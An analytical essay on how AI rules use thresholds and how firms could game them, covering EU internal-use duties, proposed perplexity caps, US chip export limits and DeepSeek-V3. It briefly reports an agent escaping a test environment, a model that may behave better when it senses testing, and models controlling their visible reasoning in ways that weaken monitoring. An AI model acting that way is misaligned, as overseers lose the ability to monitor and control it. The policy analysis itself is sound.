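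The Commission's first information requests asked more than 30 companies about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests. On 9 October, the AI Act's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

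On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

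Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the Commission would have to show that the company had assessed a model's risks badly beforehand, but not that the escape itself was a breach. It would still have to show that the Act covers the model, which is easier if the company was testing one it already sold. Both companies could object that their incidents took place before the enforcement powers began, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

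### What a developer gains by keeping its best model inside

If the developer in the earlier distillation example keeps its large model (3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) for its own staff and releases only the small one (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), its duties depend on how the Commission and the courts read the Act.

| Reading of the Act | Duties for the large internal model | Duties for the small released model |
|---|---|---|
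| Internal use does not count | None | Those for ordinary general-purpose models |
| Internal use counts | Those for systemic risk | Those for ordinary general-purpose models |
| The two are one model | Those for systemic risk | Those for systemic risk |

If internal use does not count, the developer avoids the systemic-risk duties while its staff use the stronger model every day. But its legal position would not be very strong. Article 2(6) does not exempt it, because producing training data for a commercial product is product-oriented work. On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) does not exempt it either, because the developer is using a finished model to make another one. The developer could still argue that the large model is not essential to its service, since the small one runs without it, but it could not have built the small one in the same way without the large one.

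A company is unlikely to withhold a good product just to avoid the systemic-risk duties. If the large model would bring in €50 million a month more than the small one, and the duties cost €10 million a year, delaying release by a week would cost more than a year of compliance. The incentive matters more to a company that already wants to keep the model to itself, perhaps because it is too expensive to run for millions of customers or because it speeds up the company's research. The incentive may also affect timing, because a company that believes its duties begin at release has less reason to finish its risk assessment before giving the model to its staff.

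### Evidence on stronger unreleased models

Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Pistillo cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 well before the public could.

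None of this evidence links the practice to regulation. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than two years after OpenAI held back GPT-4. Anthropic gave a security reason for restricting Mythos. A two-month gap is also about what one would expect if a company were only testing a model and preparing its servers for launch.

A longer gap after August 2026 would be more suggestive, especially if developers began withholding models just above 10²⁵ FLOP and releasing distilled ones just below it. But outsiders rarely learn how much compute went into an unreleased model. Employees know more, and people who work with providers can report violations to the AI Office through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

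### California's rule on internal use

Section 22757.12(a)(10) of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its frontier models. The company must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Because training triggers the law, a developer with an internal model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP has these duties even if it releases only a distilled version. However, the large model in the example above is too small for SB 53 to cover.

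The duty to manage internal risk does not necessarily make accidents public. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered events like those at OpenAI. SB 53 supports his claim, since it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

SB 53 also holds a company to the wording of its own framework, which can be vague. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published a safety report with the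 model. SB 53 requires no such report if a developer doesn't release a model, so an outside group would have only the framework to rely on.

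## Limits on capability and the perplexity proposal

A limit on capability would avoid the EU's uncertainty about internal use, because a model has its abilities as soon as training ends, whether or not anyone releases it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on such limits among themselves. They want to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human ability.

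The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman fear humans might be unable to control even "perfectly aligned AI" if it were far beyond their understanding. They want companies to share the limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind. When an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

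The post leaves out most of what a working agreement would need. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It proposes perplexity as the measure, a score for how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

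### Calculating perplexity

For each token in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Suppose the test text is "The shop is closed on public holidays", each word is one token, and two models predict the last four words.

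| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| public | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| holidays | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average negative logarithm | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.24 |

Model A has a perplexity of about three, the same as a choice among three equally likely words. Model B predicts better, so its perplexity is lower. Developers usually publish the average in the second-last row, which they call the loss, instead of the perplexity. Loss and perplexity always rise and fall together.

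Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a huge amount of text. Following a proof, for example, helps to predict its last line.

Perplexity is a property of a model rather than of the system built around it. The tester records the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed text, so access to a browser, a calculator or a memory does not affect the score. For the travel agent with the company credit card, the only perplexity to measure is that of the model inside it. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score therefore gives no information about what an agent will do once it has access to other software.

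### Comparing one company's score with another's

The score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If another model split the same four words into eight tokens and gave the whole phrase the same probability as model A did, its perplexity would be 1.78 instead of 3.16. Averaging over characters instead of tokens is a simple fix, though O'Shei treats the problem as a serious obstacle.

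The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its models on its own program code, and Anthropic's losses are on a different scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this difference matters little at first, because the trend within one company's models is already informative. However, a limit that applies to every company requires testing them all on the same text, which would have to stay secret. Developers normally want good test scores, but under a cap they would want bad ones, and a developer that knew the text could worsen its score by removing similar material from its training data.

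### OpenAI's reasons

Pachocki's reasons appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Perplexity sums up a wide range of abilities in one number. It takes longer to reach a ceiling than ordinary benchmarks, on which the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may carry more risk.

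It also has an advantage over training compute, which doesn't account for improvements in how efficiently developers use their chips. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in early December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Anthropic attributes this to better algorithms. It probably wasn't trying to avoid the laws, since it has been asking legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

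### The figures Anthropic published

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses, but warned of three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

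The table shows some of the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
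| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A rule against going below 0.880 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit of 0.240 on Anthropic's scale would have stopped the unreleased August model and allowed Opus 5.5, although their scores differ only slightly.

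Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

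Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws built around pretraining would fit badly as companies moved to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but later results give this less support. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 in June 2026 to 0.225 in November, while its best capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide to capability when a company improves both stages of training together, but it fails when only one stage improves, which is what a cap would cause.

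### How a developer could work around a cap

Suppose the companies agree that no model's loss may fall below 0.240, and a developer's newest model is at 0.241. More pretraining would break the agreement, so the developer looks for other ways to improve the model.

The developer would probably start with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts thousands of programming tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that pass the tests. This doesn't change the pretrained model's loss, which is what the agreement limits. The gains can be large. At the same loss, o1 led GPT-4o by 15.5 points.

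The developer can then improve the scaffolding. For example, if a model loses track of long tasks, the scaffolding can let it keep notes in a file. If users are willing to pay more, the developer can also use more computation on each request. A model that solves a task in 30 percent of its attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If a program can identify the correct solution, the developer can show the user only that one.

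Setting a minimum loss for each model also gives the developer a reason to choose a modular design. Suppose the minimum is 0.220, and the test text is half program code and half legal writing. One model has a loss of 0.200 on code and 0.300 on law, and a second has the reverse. Each averages 0.250, so both comply easily. A router that sends code to the first model and legal work to the second gives customers the quality of a 0.200 model in both fields, although a single model with that loss would break the agreement. This works only if specialising improves each model that much, and the system would do worse on work that mixes law and code.

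Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much progress would remain under a cap. He studied 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained version. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

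If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov does not count this against the proposal, since half the speed might be the right amount of slowing. But he is unsure whether the result would carry over, and a cap would change the conditions he measured. Companies would move money from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could speed up the remaining progress. That progress could also slow down if reinforcement learning can add only so much to a pretrained model that no longer improves.

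### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise its model's loss without making the finished product worse. 机器之心 lists several of his examples. The developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) at the end of pretraining. It could also train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the test text have a different format from the text the model is used to.

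A developer could also game the formula more crudely. It could make its model give half of all probability to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text, which would halve every other probability and double the perplexity. It could then block that token in the product. In Ivanov's example, a model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, because it gives those tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable.

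An inspector with access to the model would notice a missing letter. An unusual learning rate is harder to object to, because developers have many honest reasons to choose one. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising the loss. Lowering a finished model's score is riskier, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

### More reinforcement learning and safety

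The third objection matters most for how companies would build models. Kaplan expects a cap to push companies towards smaller, cheaper pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and he thinks such models could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training reinforces the bad behaviour. Faulty environments contributed to some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents.

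He supports this with an automated audit of misaligned behaviour in four models that went through later training together. Lower scores are better. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, and the other two scored 3.10 and 2.79. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being in a test and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also supports only half of his argument. It suggests that stronger pretrained models turn out better aligned, but it does not show what happens when a developer doubles the reinforcement learning on one of them.

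OpenAI has a safety reason for limiting pretraining. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to, but he replies that the monitoring models improve too. Whether they improve fast enough is an empirical question that determines which of the two companies is right about where the danger lies.

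Neither company wants to rely on loss alone. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as based on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan's alternative would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for finished models and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. It would also record how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research.

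### Testing a model with its tools

Capability scores for finished models also have a weakness, because they depend on what the tester gives the model to work with. Anthropic, for example, compared Claude models in their best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, and Fable 5.2's three-point lead over it may be partly due to this difference in configuration.

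Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model, including by improving the scaffolding, tools and prompts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three tests of agents. For the start of 2026, it predicted that agents with low elicitation would solve 54 percent of the software repairs in one test, and agents with high elicitation 87 percent. Only the second group would exceed a limit of 70 percent, although much of the difference between the groups is outside the models.

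Under a limit on capability, a developer would benefit from poor elicitation, since a model tested with a clumsy browser and ten minutes per task looks less capable than it is. For models with systemic risk, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses this by requiring signatories to test with enough computation, tools, prompting and fine-tuning that the results do not understate what the model can do. Their efforts must at least match those of plausible misusers, and the tools must resemble those the model will have in expected products.

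This covers a chain of parts that the provider can foresee. A provider that sells a coding assistant has to consider how the model performs inside that assistant. It cannot test scaffolding that a customer invents a year later, or a combination with another company's unreleased model. For those cases, a capability limit would require new tests after release, and someone would have to pay for them.

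### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to limit AI capability. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

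The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Cappelletti describes the first as covering systems that exceed human ability, but it also covers systems that only match it, which is a considerably lower bar. The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

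The definitions refer to systems, so they fit a modular product better than perplexity does. Suppose a company sells a research assistant made of a planning program, a coding model and a chemistry model. The assistant matches people across a broad range of tasks, although none of its parts does. The ban would apply to the assistant because it is an AI system and has that ability.

The answer is less clear if the company sells the three parts separately and customers connect them. The planning program might count as a system that someone can "easily" modify, if spending an afternoon connecting it to the other two counts as modifying it. By the same reasoning, the chemistry model and almost any other useful tool would count too. The bill would also punish attempts to circumvent the ban, which would deter a company from splitting its assistant for that purpose. But three unrelated suppliers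 with no common plan would not be circumventing the ban. The customer who connected their parts would be the one developing a banned system, perhaps without knowing it.

Someone would also have to measure whether a system's abilities are broad enough. A single average, like perplexity, cannot distinguish a model that is fairly good at everything from one that is excellent at half the test and poor at the rest. The 2025 framework by Burden and colleagues could, because it scores a model separately on four broad abilities. For example, if a law required a score of at least 3 on every ability, neither a model scoring 4, 4, 1 and 1 nor one scoring 1, 1, 4 and 4 would count as general.

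Taking the better score for each ability would give the pair a 4 on all four abilities, but this assumes that a router can always send the work to the right model. Checking a contract with a faulty interest formula requires careful reading and mathematics at the same time, and both models might miss the error. A regulator would have to test the pair as a unit to find out what it can do.

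## AI chips redesigned to fit export thresholds

US export limits on AI chips use the chip as the unit of regulation, and there is direct evidence that they have affected chip design. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips developers use to train large models, has changed its products at least twice to fit the limits. Outsiders have found little evidence that developers redesign AI models to stay outside a rule's scope.

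### The joint limit of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, introduced the limits in October 2022. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for export to China, which BIS would normally refuse, if it met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all its inputs and outputs except those to memory.
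- Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The rule multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because chips work faster on shorter numbers. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The first condition, on connection speed, matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the connections are slow, the processors spend much of their time waiting.

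Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a processing score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections to other chips in the same machine carry 600 GB/s. Because the restrictions applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia made the A800, which has the A100's full processing speed but NVLink connections of 400 GB/s. It did the same with the newer H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting H800 has 400 GB/s instead of 900, along with slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. The H800 kept a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

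Nvidia clearly made the change to comply with the export controls. Zhao and colleagues, engineers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, attribute it to "regulatory compliance", and Export Compliance Daily gives the same reason for both chips. When Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, it told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Companies seldom admit to such redesigns, but Nvidia's customers needed to know they could legally buy the chip.

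The A800 comes close to boundary gaming, because a buyer who needed only a few chips, or who could arrange the work so that the chips exchanged less data, got almost the same product as before.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS closed this route a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the joint limit, and National Law Review explains that the new version dropped interconnect speed and restricted any chip that exceeded either of two other measures:

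total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's die in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The strictest control requires a licence for a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lighter control, under which an exporter may only have to notify BIS in advance, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

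Nvidia's published specifications give the following values.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | NVLink (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 |

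The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a density of 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. It exceeds both limits, as do the A800 and the H800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision, has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a density of 2.91. Its TPP is 32 points below the lower threshold and its density is slightly below 3.2, so even the lighter control did not apply to it.

BIS added the density threshold to prevent workarounds such as replacing one large chip with several small ones, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's summary. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design in half and sold the halves separately, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800. But each would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a licence. Unlike the EU's aggregation rule for hiring software,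 the density threshold catches splitting without adding the parts together, because cutting a chip into equal parts doesn't change its ratio of performance to area.

The density limits do not apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a chip equal to a quarter of an A100, with a TPP of 1,248, falls under neither control. A buyer would need four times as many of these chips and would have to connect them all, which costs money and slows down training. A designer can also lower the density by putting less processing on a large die, roughly as Nvidia did with the H20. The H20 has the same die area as the H100 but about 15 percent of its processing speed, so Nvidia used a lot of expensive silicon for a fairly slow chip.

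The interconnect column is the table's most convincing evidence that export rules shaped the chips. While BIS counted interconnect speed, Nvidia cut it and left processing unchanged. Once BIS counted processing and density instead, Nvidia cut processing and restored the interconnect to 900 GB/s. Ordinary changes in demand are unlikely to explain this reversal, because it came right after the rule changed and occurred only in the chips for China.

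The H20 was much weaker for training, but it reads parameters from memory faster than the standard H100, and a chip running a finished model spends much of its time doing this. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had moved the limit again and now required a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, the features Nvidia had kept.

### From the chip to its user

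Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS repeated this rule in guidance on 31 May 2026 because many companies were unsure which rules it was still enforcing.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. US export law therefore briefly had a threshold for models as well as one for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

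In January 2026 BIS moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review of license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Compute Law Blog gives the limits for this review as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so Nvidia could apply to sell China a standard product instead of designing a special one.

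The conditions for such a licence leave little room for redesign. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must also show that the combined TPP of its exports will not exceed half the combined TPP it has shipped to American customers. Ten weak chips use up as much of this allowance as one chip ten times as strong, so splitting the same performance across weaker chips does not let an exporter ship more of it.

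A Chinese company could still get around the export limits by renting time on chips in another country. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for such customers. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

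Each chip's TPP still matters, but only as part of the data centre's total. A rack of H100s may need a new licence once it serves a Chinese laboratory, even if it needed none while serving a Brazilian bank. Replacing the H100s with a larger number of weaker controlled chips would not avoid the requirement, because the data centre's total would stay the same.

Under the rule, data-centre operators can avoid needing a licence by changing how their sites are linked, rather than by changing the chips. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and work as a unit through a network. If an operator has three linked sites that each provide Chinese customers with a total processing performance of 5 million, the total is 15 million and the operator needs a licence. If it disconnects the sites, BIS counts each one separately, and each is below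 the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether BIS might add their sites together, and to consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule does not appear to add up what one customer rents from unrelated operators. A Chinese laboratory might rent 11 million from each of three companies, for a total of 33 million. The laboratory would struggle to train one large model across three unconnected data centres, but it could train three smaller ones and combine them in a product. The rule may therefore encourage the companies it targets to build modular systems, though it is too recent for anyone to have observed this. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the counting method.

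### How the H800 affected DeepSeek-V3

The earlier chip limits have had time to affect how models are designed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, and published an unusually detailed account of how it did so.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In most layers, a routing mechanism sends each token to eight of 256 small expert networks, and one additional expert processes every token. During training, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 chips in eight machines.

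Data therefore has to move between chips, over NVLink at about 160 GB/s within a machine and over the slower InfiniBand network at 50 GB/s between machines. If a token's eight experts were in eight different machines, InfiniBand would have to carry the token's data to all eight. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four machines. InfiniBand carries the data once to each of these machines, and NVLink then distributes it to the right chips.

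This limit affects which experts the model uses. For each token, the router scores every expert, adds up the two best scores in each machine, and picks the four machines with the highest sums. It then chooses eight experts from those machines. Suppose one machine's best experts score 0.9 and 0.1, and another's score 0.6 and 0.5. The second machine ranks higher, with a sum of 1.1 against 1.0, so the token may never reach the expert that scored 0.9. Since experts learn from the tokens they receive, the layout of the cluster influences the model's parameters as well as the speed of training.

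Communication also takes up part of each chip. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, about 15 percent, to move data between the two networks. Even then, communication would have taken roughly as long as computation. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe that runs both at the same time, so the chips are rarely idle.

The export rule may explain only some of this. Zhao and colleagues wrote about the same model five months later, and their account helps separate the rule's effects from those of other causes.

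| Design choice | DeepSeek's reason | Connection to the export limit |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Too inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed | Direct |
| At most four machines per token | InfiniBand is much slower than NVLink | Weak, since the rule slowed NVLink and not InfiniBand |
| 20 processing units reserved for communication | Keeps both networks fully used | Partial |
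| DualPipe | Hides the time that communication takes | Partial; it also helps where communication is light |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Faster calculation and less memory | None stated |
| Compressed attention memory | Cheaper to run, especially on long texts | None stated |

Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation among several chips, which must then exchange results in every layer. It is common in training large models and depends on very fast connections. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided it in training because of the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek's technical report instead emphasizes that memory savings made tensor parallelism, which it calls "costly", unnecessary. Both explanations can be true, but this is still the clearest case of an export threshold changing how a developer trained a model.

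The four-machine limit is the best-known example, but a weaker one. It shows that hardware can shape a model, but DeepSeek might well have adopted it without export controls. NVLink is nominally about four times as fast as InfiniBand on the H800. On an unrestricted H100 it would be about nine times as fast, which would have given DeepSeek even more reason to keep data inside a machine.

The last two rows describe efficiency improvements that any developer would want. Calculating with 8-bit numbers can in theory double the speed of the operations that use them, and in DeepSeek's tests it changed the training loss by less than 0.25 percent. The compressed attention memory needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's previous model already used this compression and the mixture-of-experts design. A shortage of chips may have made such savings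 more urgent. Zhao and colleagues do not say what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, but they mention that the network could have connected 16,384 and that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

The export limit affected how DeepSeek distributed the parts of a single model but gave it no reason to build several models. If anything, slow connections between chips make it harder to spread a model's experts over many of them.

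### Why software is harder to measure

Thresholds work unusually well for chips because chip specifications are easy to check. BIS takes the processing speed from the manufacturer's manual or brochure, a laboratory can verify it, and anyone can measure the die. Nvidia therefore knew exactly which specifications would keep a chip under the limit, and outsiders can see from a table of specifications that its redesigned chips fell just below it. A vendor of hiring software has no such number for "materially influences a decision", so even a vendor that wanted its product to fall barely outside the high-risk category could not be sure that it did.

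Software also has no equivalent of die area. Splitting a chip in half halves both its processing power and its area, so the density stays the same and a density threshold still applies to each half. A developer can divide a hiring product by function, step, customer or company, and can change the division with the next update. Depending on the division, one half may have all of the product's ability to rank applicants or none of it. No ratio stays constant across all these divisions, so the European Commission has to consider what the parts do together.

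Nvidia also had more at stake. A chip above the threshold was almost impossible to sell in China, while a high-risk AI system is legal to sell in the EU once its provider has met the requirements. Nvidia's willingness to redesign a chip to keep a whole market is weak evidence of what a company would do to save €30,000 on a risk file. However, rearranging software is much cheaper than producing a new version of a chip, and a company can do it without publishing a specification sheet. The known examples may come from hardware partly because redesigned hardware is easier to see.

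## GPT-5 and the commercial reasons for combining models

A redesign is harder to see in software than in a chip, but OpenAI has published enough about GPT-5 to show how its parts fit together and changed. When it launched on 7 August 2025, GPT-5 was a set of models with a router that picked one for each question. By September 2026, OpenAI had removed most of the routing from ChatGPT, apparently for commercial reasons.

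### Five models and a router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models. Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of both models handled further questions.

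| Model | Predecessor | Where OpenAI offered it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT, after the usage limit |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT and the API (the interface for outside developers) |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | ChatGPT, after the usage limit, and the API |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | The API |

A sixth name, gpt-5-thinking-pro, referred to a setting that let gpt-5-thinking use extra computation in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for this setting, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good enough guide.

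As the second column shows, OpenAI already had separate fast and reasoning models before GPT-5. The main change at launch was that users no longer had to choose between them. OpenAI also said in the system card that it planned to integrate these abilities into a single model "in the near future".

### What became of the router

Fortune (2025) reported that after an outcry from users, OpenAI fixed GPT-5's faulty routing and brought GPT-4o back for some subscribers. In December 2025 it removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, who now got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI's release note, which gave the reason as "to maximise choice".

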